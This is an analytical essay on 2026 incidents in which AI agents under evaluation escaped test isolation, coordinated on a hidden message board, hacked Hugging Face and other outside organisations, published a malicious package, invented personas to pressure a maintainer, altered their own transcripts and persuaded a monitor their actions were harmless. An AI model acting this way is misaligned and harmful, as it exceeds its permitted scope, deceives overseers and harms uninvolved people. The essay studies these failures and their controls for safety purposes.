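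OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability and relied on an isolated test environment to contain them. Agents working on separate tasks found a way to leave messages for each other and to reach the internet. Between July 11 and 13, without being told to, they broke into Hugging Face's live systems to look for anything that would help them pass the test. OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer, so it could change the model as well as the controls.

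### The first two statements

Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. The disclosure described an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system" and referred to a "swarm". It also said that two flaws in how the company's servers processed datasets had let the attacker in. Hugging Face fixed both flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, started replacing credentials, and changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes on "any day of the week". The attack had taken place over a weekend, so weekend alerts may have been slow, but Hugging Face did not say so.

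Hugging Face could fix only its own defences, because it could not retrain an unknown attacker's model.

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It wrote that the models had been "hyperfocused" on the test and had gone to "extreme lengths" to solve it. This is mostly goal wording, although OpenAI also used the word "cheat". OpenAI named few failures of its own. It said it had deliberately left its usual safeguards off, and it promised stronger protections and monitoring for internal tests. It called the test environment "highly isolated" and attributed the escape to a previously unknown flaw in another company's software.

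OpenAI did not mention any earlier warnings in its statement, though the people who wrote it may not have known about them yet. A week later, OpenAI added seven bullet points, and Hugging Face published a 23-page postmortem that OpenAI had contributed to (Fortune, 2026). Critics had already asked for more information by then, including how the model had rationalized its behaviour, according to an earlier Fortune article.

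The word "rogue" came from journalists and does not appear in OpenAI's statement. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) attributes the claim to OpenAI, but quotes the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as calling the event "a significant security incident". The programmer Simon Willison applied a different moral term to the company itself, writing that OpenAI's statement "confesses" that its agent software was responsible.

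### What OpenAI's staff had seen

OpenAI's technical report of August 26 describes a series of warnings that began about six weeks before the attack. Many of these warnings involved Artifactory, a service that gave agents access to software packages.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Left notes for each other in Artifactory during training | Nothing reported |
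| May 26 | Reached the internet without permission | Around this time, one team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator rights over Artifactory | An alert led responders to the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| July 4–7 | Used Artifactory so heavily that it failed | Investigated, blocked the known routes, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
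| July 8 | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Nothing reported |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Nothing reported; Hugging Face shut the agents out |
| July 19–21 | Broke into some of OpenAI's own systems | Responded to an alert, stopped the tests and connected them to the Hugging Face attack |

On June 27 the responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board. OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff thought the run could continue. The agents were supposed to be hacking, so the staff may have taken an alert about hacking as a sign that the test was working. OpenAI also does not report how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless, which makes it hard to judge the decision fairly.

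The response in early July shows the danger of looking only for technical faults. Responders found that agents had taken control of Artifactory. They removed a credential that many agents shared, blocked the routes they knew about and reported a flaw to the software's developer. These were strong corrective actions against those hazards. Rebuilding the service erased the message board as a side effect. According to OpenAI, the leaders of the response did not know about the board or understand why communication between agents mattered. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on July 8.

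In a September update to *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI wrote that it had first understood the intrusion "primarily as a security issue". It now attributed the intrusion to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

Some of those tasks may have been impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task:

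**(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47**

This is strong evidence that agents turned to the board when they were stuck, although it doesn't show whether their tasks were impossible or just very hard. OpenAI has since blocked ExploitGym from running, and it plans to train models to recognize a broken task and stop. Its published plan doesn't include checking for impossible tasks before a test begins, which would remove the hazard instead of relying on the model to recognize it.

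OpenAI also found that its training had encouraged the behaviour. When agents could not finish a training task with the tools they had, some explored parts of the system they were not supposed to touch, and the training process sometimes rewarded them for it. This probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack. Describing what the agents were trying to do thus helped OpenAI find a fault in its training process that a list of open network routes would not have included.

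Another failure was that OpenAI did not monitor these tests with the software it used to read the chain of thought of many of its agents. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors after studying this attack. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and on June 27 the staff let the run continue. OpenAI has now told responders to pause the activity behind the most serious alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. This rule is better than a reminder to be careful, because responders who are unsure must pause the activity.

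### Two texts from the same day

OpenAI's technical report is drier in tone than the accompanying blog post. The report attributes the agents' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" and mostly uses technical terms such as "reward hacking", which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. The blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), calls the event a "warning shot", describes an "ecosystem of misalignment" and says that agents "set their sights on" OpenAI's internal networks.

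OpenAI's blog post is more vivid than its technical report and also more direct about the company's mistakes. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the blog post, it wrote "should have" and added that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early warnings had contributed to the incident. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) goes further than either text, since OpenAI wrote only that it could or should have responded sooner.

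| Account | Words for the agents' conduct | Organizational failures named |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 16 | "Swarm", "attacker" | Two flaws in its own dataset processing; alerts that needed improvement |
| OpenAI, July 21 | "Hyperfocused", "cheat" | Safeguards switched off on purpose; protections and monitoring that needed strengthening |
| OpenAI, technical report, August 26 | "Reward hacking", "agent collective" | Shared credentials, weak isolation, missing monitors, tasks no model had solved, training that rewarded probing, early signs not acted on |
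| OpenAI, blog post, August 26 | "Swarm", "ecosystem of misalignment" | Much the same, with a clearer admission of poor escalation |
| METR and Redwood Research, August 26 | "Recruiter", "cheating", "unethical" | Impossible tasks, and a package service that did not keep agents apart; most other failures outside its scope |

The comparison shows that vivid wording doesn't always go with a short list of failures. It can't show that the wording had no effect, because OpenAI had five more weeks to investigate between its first statement and its August reports, and customers, journalists and officials were demanding an explanation. OpenAI might have found the same failures, or more, if everyone had written in purely mechanical terms.

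### What the outside investigators could study

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. Roughly 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

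The investigators described the agents in more human terms than OpenAI did. Agents "expressed great excitement" on finding the board, and some "volunteered" for experiments that put their own tasks at risk. But most of these words, unlike "went rogue", refer to specific behaviour that a reader can check. A "recruiter", for example, was an agent that another agent had assigned to persuade others to run risky experiments.

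This attention to reasoning led METR to a different account of the agents' motive. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. According to METR, they were mainly looking for clues about how the test was scored. Many already had the right answers but believed that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended method. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they had. If METR is right, keeping the solutions off Hugging Face would not have been a sufficient remedy, because the agents would still have had their main reason for attacking it. OpenAI's blog post is closer to METR's view, since it acknowledges that many agents kept attacking after they had found the correct answers.

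The agents' reasoning also explains why agents on the same board acted differently, which a list of their permissions could not. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% soon joined in. METR found that they recognized the attack as out of scope and unethical, but thought it would help their "peers". OpenAI quotes other agents that declined, including one that reasoned, "clearly unethical. We won't." Another hesitated until an agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and then treated the message as authorization. A postmortem that listed only permissions would also give OpenAI no reason to train its models to distrust instructions from other agents, which OpenAI now plans to do.

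The transcripts are not fully reliable evidence, because agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them, apparently as tests. OpenAI wrote that the attempts it had observed did not affect the logs its graders and monitors see, but METR found altered entries in the transcripts it received. The two organizations may have been referring to different logs. Even so, investigators should not assume that an agent's log is accurate if the agent could change it.

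There was also too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse the transcripts. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. An AI analyst can therefore introduce its own framing problem by describing an agent's conduct too kindly.

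### What the scope left out

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question, the only one directly about the agents' surroundings. The first six resemble questions METR had already proposed for such investigations.

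OpenAI also set the dates, from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the signs seen in May. The June 27 alert fell within those dates, but none of the questions were about how the staff had responded to it.

| Subject | Who examined it |
|---|---|
| The agents' actions, reasoning and cooperation | METR and Redwood Research, as well as OpenAI |
| How training produced the behaviour | OpenAI |
| Why the safeguards failed | OpenAI, with outside security advisers |
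| Why staff did not stop the June run, and how OpenAI decided to resume in July | OpenAI, which was still reviewing its processes in August |
| Whether the planned fixes are good enough | OpenAI and its advisers |

As a result, readers know far more about how the agents reasoned than about how OpenAI's staff did. METR published many excerpts from the agents' chains of thought, but nobody published an account from the team that saw the message board in May or the staff on call in June. In Woods and Cook's terms, only the agents received a second story, an explanation of why their actions made sense to them at the time.

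The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noticed the same gap in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complaining that OpenAI's technical report gave no employee's reasoning and asking who at the company had known what, and when. He also wrote that the team in May had decided not to interfere or pass the information up, but OpenAI's report does not establish that. It records what the team saw and that the leaders handling the July incident did not know about it, but not what happened in between.

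Readers could learn this without the names of the people involved. A blameless account could describe what the alert looked like on June 27, what else was happening that day and whom the staff thought they had to inform. Legal pressure makes it harder to be this candid. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena and that other states had asked it to preserve documents.

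The investigators were not fully independent of OpenAI. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and the investigators changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on it. They wrote that they had kept in mind the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, but that they stood by their conclusions. They also said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to those conclusions, except where the report notes it.

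There are still good reasons to study the agents' behaviour first. OpenAI's security staff had already looked for technical faults in early July, and their fixes did not stop the agents. Evidence about behaviour can also be lost quickly. After the attack, OpenAI cut off access to the model that had led it, so METR could not run new tests on it and had to work from transcripts. Focusing on behaviour may also have helped the researchers get access. OpenAI let them return twice and gave them a much fuller set of transcripts, and it might not have invited them at all if they had insisted on judging its managers.

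But people's memories change too. Once OpenAI's staff knew that the agents had attacked Hugging Face, they could no longer see the June alert as they had at the time. Someone could have interviewed them the same week that METR was reading transcripts. Investigating the agents' behaviour first is reasonable if someone examines the organization soon afterwards and publishes the results.

### Disagreements about the framing

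Ann Dooms, a mathematician at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, accused OpenAI of encouraging the story that its models had "gone rogue". In an article published by the university, Dooms blamed a poor scoring system, weak detection of the agents' actions and flaws in the test environment. Dooms argued that these "serious technical blunders" did not dominate the public debate because anthropomorphism "shields them from scrutiny" and even earns OpenAI admiration. Dooms also criticized the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose account of three successive "AI civilisations" had gone viral.

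OpenAI's use of phrases such as "ecosystem of misalignment" supports the broader complaint, although the word "rogue" does not appear in its July statement or its August blog post. The claim about scrutiny is harder to defend, because Axios opened its article with the warnings OpenAI had missed, and state officials were already investigating. Dooms may be right about the wider public, since millions of people can hear about AI civilizations without learning about the June 27 alert, but nobody has measured how much attention each version received.

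Dooms's mechanical account also leaves out an important failure. Dooms wrote that the agents had been able to act "unnoticed", but OpenAI's staff noticed their activity in May and again in June and did not stop it. Better detection would therefore not have been enough.

Others saw the intrusion as a "normal accident", a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow. Writing after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, Perrow argued that even flawless management cannot prevent some failures in very complex systems. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies this idea to OpenAI and compares the intrusion to the Morris worm of 1988. The worm, an experimental program, spread out of control to about 6,000 computers and led to the creation of a national computer emergency team. Perrow thought society might have to redesign or abandon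 some dangerous technologies, but the Foundation would rather accept some accidents and build institutions that learn from them.

The theory fits part of the evidence. Unsolvable tasks, persistent agents, a shared service and unknown software flaws combined in a way that might have been hard to predict in April. But the article appeared nine days before OpenAI's technical report, and its case now looks weaker. By July 7 OpenAI's staff had seen the message board, unauthorized internet access and a takeover of Artifactory, so much of the combination had already happened and they did not need to predict it. Calling an accident inevitable can also give investigators a reason to stop investigating, even when the writer wants them to learn from the accident.

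Dean Ball, OpenAI's vice president of strategic futures, emphasized the agents' coordination. The Foundation for American Innovation quotes him as worrying about an "ecology" of agents that operated "undetected for weeks" and then carried out large attacks together. He worried even more that criminals or hostile states would build such groups on purpose. METR's findings support this emphasis. The agents shared credentials and discoveries, divided the work, and achieved things that the investigators thought a single agent of similar ability probably could not have.

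But the group was not especially well organized. Agents overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause, and METR could not tell how much of their cooperation was helpful or distracting. "Undetected" also needs correcting, because OpenAI has now described what its staff saw in May and June. The emphasis on coordination is most useful when it leads to specific controls. OpenAI plans to make unauthorized communication between agents a reason to escalate an incident. With such a rule in June, the on-call staff could have recognized that a message board was serious even if the hacking looked like part of the test.

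## How Anthropic revised an account that blamed misconfiguration

OpenAI first understood the Hugging Face intrusion as a security problem and only later as a problem with its models too. Anthropic similarly changed its mind about intrusions by its Claude models, and it published an account at each stage. Its first account attributed too much of the models' behavior to a real technical fault, which is the opposite error to calling an agent a rogue.

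### The July account

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 runs of its own security tests. Anthropic began the search on July 23, 2026, found three incidents by the next day, and described them a week later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each test, Claude had to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the tests.

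- **Claude Opus 4.7** found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target and broke into its systems in four separate runs.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
- **An internal research model** lost contact with its target, broke into an unrelated company's application, then recognized the company as real and stopped.

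Anthropic judged all this "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the test, and alignment is whether a model reliably acts as its developers intend. Anthropic's list of control failures is longer and more candid than those most deployers have published. Nobody had checked every route to the internet beforehand or watched the logs in real time, both companies could have reviewed transcripts more thoroughly, and the prompt set no limits on where to look. Anthropic cited "a blameless postmortem culture" and planned its fixes as if it alone were responsible.

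The account of the models was weaker. Anthropic wrote that the prompt had led them to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations. This gave Claude the same benefit of the doubt that engineers get in a blameless postmortem. But the same post contained evidence against that reading. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026. It went on to look for money to buy a phone number so that it could register an email address. Anthropic conceded that such lengths "fall short of ideal behavior" and promised more training, but it did not change its diagnosis.

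Misconfiguration was a familiar explanation with an obvious cure, so it met two of Rasmussen's rules for when investigators stop looking for causes. Some outsiders also stopped at this explanation. The next day, McKerchar wrote in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, a post for the security company Sophos, that the lessons were the same as those of the Hugging Face breach, which he had called a containment story. His title presents the claim that the models didn't know the target was real as settled.

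### A case in which the internet was open on purpose

On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, disclosed that agents had taken 19 actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. An accidental internet connection could not explain the incident. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

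In the worst run, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project, then invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

Seven models attempted the challenge, but Mythos 5 took most of the problematic actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine Mythos 5 runs.

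| Model | Runs | Runs with actions against outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally prone to attacking outsiders, chance would produce a split as uneven as 9 to 1 only about 2% of the time. That calculation assumes the runs were independent, but some agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind. The other five models may also have lacked the skill for such attacks. Still, an open connection alone doesn't explain why one model attacked outsiders so much more often than another.

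UK AISI also found mistakes of its own. It had accepted the risk of internet access for earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test live. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the permitted area. But agents attacked outsiders even in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

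UK AISI was more careful than Anthropic had been about the agent's beliefs, writing that it could not yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted Anthropic's first response, which was that the incident showed the need for a conversation about how to test agents safely. Anthropic had changed its position by the end of the month. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, attributed the incidents to both poor operational security and two faults in the models.

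### Rerunning the incidents with different evidence

Anthropic set out the new diagnosis in full on September 9. It also added a fourth incident, from January, which it had missed in its first search and found while collecting transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

In its revision, Anthropic attributed the models' conduct to biased reasoning (reading evidence selectively in ways that justify the next action) and recklessness (continuing with a task even when this could cause harm). It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and explained that it had rushed to disclose the incidents.

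The first new evidence came from a closer reading of the transcripts. Anthropic showed each result Mythos 5 had received during its run to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the session. The copies classified 79% of the results as probably coming from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled its evidence as real in only three places, or about 1% of its actions. The model could therefore identify signs of real systems, but it rarely did so during the task.

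The researchers then cut the transcripts at important moments, changed one thing, and let the model continue. Wang and colleagues' comparison versions use the same idea, but here the researchers usually changed the evidence and kept the hazard.

| Model | Change that made little difference | Change that made a large difference |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the systems were real: it went ahead in about 45% of reruns with or without them | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet: it never uploaded the package by its original route |
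| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old: it acted against the company in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% before | A banner forbidding access: 23%. A note from the operator: 0% |
| Internal research model | None reported | A sentence in its own reasoning that the company was real: it stopped in 100% of reruns, compared with 5.5% before |

The result for Mythos 5 is the strongest evidence against the July account. Adding signs of reality raised the share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but did not measurably change its behavior. If a mistaken belief had been the main cause, correcting it should have reduced the attacks. In 22% of the reruns with the plain statement, the model still looked for a simulated place to upload the package.

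Opus 4.7, by contrast, accepted that the company was real but assumed that it had permission, so evidence about permission worked and evidence that the company was real was irrelevant. A single description, such as "the models thought it was a simulation", would have hidden this difference and suggested the wrong remedy for one model.

A further test suggests that Mythos 5 continued partly because it had already started. When the researchers inserted a reminder that only the named systems were in scope, the model stopped immediately in 90% of reruns. When they placed the same reminder three steps earlier, it stopped in only 40%. In July Anthropic thought that a clear statement of scope in the prompt would probably have kept Claude off the internet. That may be true of a statement at the start, before the model has committed to a plan, but the reminder lost much of its effect within three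 steps, which is a reason not to rely on such a statement.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran similar tests on the UK AISI incident. They edited the summary the model used to track its work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Once they had added about four, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm someone and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every rerun they observed, even with all 16. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 reruns. Six of the seven models they compared often attacked in situations where the models themselves said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

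The two groups shared findings as they worked, so these results are not a fully independent check. Both groups also used simulated responses in their longer reruns, so a model that suspected it was in a simulation during those reruns was correct. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of these tests because it so often suspected a simulation.

### Measurements inside the model

Anthropic also looked for a mismatch between what Mythos 5 wrote and what its internal activity represented. One tool turns that activity into a plain-language description. Mythos 5 called its environment simulated in 234 of its actions. In 44 of them (19%), the tool's description indicated that the environment was real, although the surrounding text expressed no doubt. A second tool found signs of uncertainty slightly more often in sentences that called the environment simulated (11.6% of positions) than in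 comparable sentences (8.2%).

Anthropic rightly calls these results inconclusive on their own. The first tool can produce false descriptions, and the second only scores single words. The first tool's description of some answers as "building a justification for continuing" may only have summarized the text, because the model was writing an argument for continuing.

Questioning the models also gave mixed results. Mythos 5 admitted possible real harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read. When the researchers followed an admission by asking why it was carrying on, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%. Opus 4.7 gave in more readily. It usually claimed to have permission, but withdrew the claim every time the researchers asked who had granted it. Like the PocketOS confession, such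 concessions prove little, so the reruns are better evidence than the answers.

Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. The case for biased reasoning rests on the model interpreting the same evidence differently once it had committed to a plan, so it doesn't require an agreed definition of belief.

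### A reassuring trend that did not hold up

In July, Anthropic cited the conduct of the newest of the three models as one reason for "cautious optimism". That model had stopped after recognizing a real target, while the oldest had continued. Anthropic warned, however, that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

The reruns undermined this. Starting from the point where the research model had stopped, it stopped again within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. Anthropic does not know whether the chance is fresh each time. If it is, the model would have roughly an even chance of stopping within 120 actions:

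**1 − (1 − 0.055)¹² ≈ 0.49**

If instead one decision to continue makes the next more likely, the model might never have stopped. In either case, the July account treated one lucky run as a sign of how the model behaves.

Newer models seem to behave better, though not well enough to rely on. Anthropic built simulated tests in which the only solution lay outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs. Two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs. These figures probably exaggerate the everyday risk, because the software running the tests is designed to provoke bad behaviour.

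### The monitor that accepted the model's explanation

One of Anthropic's monitors, a model that reads transcripts after the event and flags dangerous conduct, made the same mistake that the company's staff made in July. When Anthropic tried it on the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the agent's reasoning led it to treat them as having no real consequences. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%.

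Hiding the reasoning from every monitor would be a poor solution, however. The same monitor caught the research model's intrusion only because that model had written about the harm it was causing. Its actions alone looked like a normal exercise. It would be safer to run one monitor with access to the reasoning and another without it, and to have a person check when either raises an alarm. Anthropic says it is making its monitor harder to persuade. Its newer monitors, which block actions before they happen, reliably caught these behaviours in its tests.

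### What each diagnosis led Anthropic to fix

Anthropic kept its first diagnosis when it added the second. It still believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. It also holds that Claude should behave properly when other safeguards fail. The intrusions required both an open connection and a model that would use it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) likewise describes secure test environments as essential however models behave, and alignment as an additional part of what went wrong.

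The two diagnoses call for different corrective actions. Most of the actions below come from the August 31 post, and the rest come from the September assessment.

| Change | Fault it addresses | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| No internet access by default, with a check before every test | Isolation | Someone carrying out the check |
| Software that blocks an attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person | Isolation | The software recognizing the attempt |
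| A supervised trial in which the model tries to escape before testing begins | Isolation | The trial finding the same gaps as later runs |
| Confirmation that each challenge has a solution | Both | Someone attempting the challenge first |
| Limits written as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims | Both | The model obeying |
| Repair or removal of training tasks that reward cheating | Behaviour | Reviewers acting on warnings |
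| Training tasks that reward the model for stopping at a legitimate obstacle | Behaviour | The lesson carrying over to new situations |
| Tests before release that have no permitted solution | Behaviour | The tests resembling real use |

Blocking internet access is the strongest of these, since it removes the hazard whatever the model does. But a company can't cut off an agent whose job requires the internet, and for those agents the last three rows matter more. Rewording the instruction about scope is the weakest, although it also corrects something false that Anthropic had told its models about their environment, which made it harder for them to interpret what they found.

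By studying the models' conduct, Anthropic found more failures of its own. Its audits before release had not warned of misalignment this severe. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with early forms of tasks meant to teach the model appropriate limits. It released the other, partly because employees found it much more usable. In a later comparison, the released model scored 4.1 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, and a version trained with a broader set of such tasks scored 2.8. Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake, though it has not found a single root cause. The August post adds that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms.

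The finding about the Mythos 5 decision is the kind Argyris associated with double-loop learning, because it concerns how the company weighs usability against safety. Anthropic says it will not accept this sort of compromise with more powerful models. Investigators who stopped at the network setting would have had no reason to examine the decision.

The fourth incident suggests another control that is easy to overlook, which is a working way for the model to end its task. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own task impossible and tried eight times to give up, but a fault in Anthropic's test software stopped the command from working. The model eventually broke into an outsider's machine. In a rerun of the research model's incident, the researchers gave that model a way to end the task without penalty, and it did so every time within four steps of finding that its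 target was gone. A working exit takes little effort to provide and does not depend on the model being especially well behaved, yet Anthropic's August list of practices for its testing partners does not include one.

### METR's investigation

Anthropic's posts describe the models' reasoning in much more detail than the staff's. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular but does not explain what each company thought the other had done, or why nobody noticed for months. The outside investigation of OpenAI had a similar gap.

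METR's investigation of Anthropic could fill this gap. By September 9, Anthropic had signed an agreement that lets its employees share confidential information with METR and gives METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The first term was eight weeks and could be extended. Järviniemi and colleagues report that UK AISI was also giving METR access to its own transcripts for an independent review.

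METR does not appear to have published either investigation by early December 2026. It has published two other reviews of Anthropic's work that are easy to confuse with them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the Risk Report, which Anthropic wrote in August. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) covers AI that speeds up AI research. For now, the revised diagnosis rests on work by Anthropic and UK AISI, which were both investigating tests they had commissioned or run.

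### What the change of wording did

In July Anthropic wrote repeatedly about what Claude "believed", so its revision in September wasn't simply a change from a mechanical account to a psychological one. In July it used the belief to support a mechanical diagnosis, that a wrong setting had misled the model and needed fixing. In September it treated the belief as a claim to test. It could then ask questions it had treated as settled, such as whether the model would have stopped if it had known the truth and whether it was thinking about permission at all. Dennett defended goal wording because it yields predictions, and here a failed prediction was useful. If an agent attacked only because it thought its targets were fake, it should have backed off when it got better evidence that they were real, and Mythos 5 mostly didn't.

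Anthropic defined "recklessness" as a tendency that a rerun can measure, although the word sounds like a moral verdict. Stokel-Walker's Scientific American article, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, carried the headline that agents "went 'rogue' again", a phrase that gives an investigator nothing comparable to test.

Better questions contributed to the change, but Anthropic also had six more weeks, a second incident involving the same model, and an upcoming review by METR. It might have reached the same diagnosis while describing the model in less human terms. Its incentives also differed from a deployer's. Fernhill would find it convenient to blame the model because somebody else trained it. Anthropic sells the model, so a wrong setting in a partner's test environment was the less damaging explanation, and readers should have been slower to accept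 it for that reason.

The new questions also came up outside Anthropic. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI tested whether the model would attack outsiders during a simulated hacking exercise. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. There would have been little reason to run that test if the July diagnosis had been complete.

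## Writing a postmortem that covers both the agent and its controls

Fernhill has a log and a few engineers to work with, and its customers want their bookings back, whereas Anthropic had the model, its training records and six weeks to correct its first account. Fernhill can still investigate both the agent and its own controls if it has kept the right records and asks about each. None of the research so far tested a complete method for doing this, so some of the advice in this section rests on experiments and some only on judgment.

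### Three kinds of cause and the records they need

Ezell and colleagues published a framework in August 2025 that sorts the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors are the agent's training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt and scaffolding, which stay the same from one job to the next. Contextual factors belong to the particular job, such as the wording of the task, the tools the agent had and the information it came across. Cognitive errors are failures to observe, understand, decide or act properly. These errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, but system and contextual factors lead to them.

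Here, "cognitive" describes a visible flaw in what the agent wrote or did, and doesn't imply a human-like mind. Someone writing a postmortem can likewise describe errors that a reader can look for in the log, such as "the agent did not check which database the key opened," rather than writing "the agent did not care."

| Kind of cause | Questions for Fernhill | Records that help to answer them |
|---|---|---|
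| System | Did the system prompt cover refused commands? Had a recent update changed the model? | System prompt, scaffolding logs, documentation, change logs |
| Contextual | Did the request name the test copy? How did the agent get a key to live data? | The engineer's request, the files the agent read, each tool's permissions and errors |
| Cognitive | Did the agent notice that the key was for live data? Did it consider asking someone? | Chain of thought, commands and replies |

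The chain of thought and the record of the agent's actions help identify all three kinds of cause. Records about tools are easier to overlook. Ezell and colleagues want companies to record how the agent gained access to each tool, including whose credentials it used, and what state the tool was in before, during and after the event.

Ezell and colleagues use a flaw called EchoLeak to show what investigators cannot learn without such records. In 2025, security researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw. From the public information, Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether Copilot had wrongly treated the hidden text as a request from its user, or had identified it as malicious and followed it anyway. Marking outside text more clearly might prevent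 the first problem but not the second.

An organization also has to keep its logs until somebody needs them. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic's default in 2025 was to keep inputs and outputs for 30 days, and that some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing. They recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending it for risky work or an investigation. Because logs often contain personal data, the incident report can include a redacted version. Fernhill should also store the logs where the agent can't edit them. METR argued in October 2026 that companies should protect their tools for observing agents as security-critical infrastructure, and the altered transcripts at OpenAI are good evidence for this.

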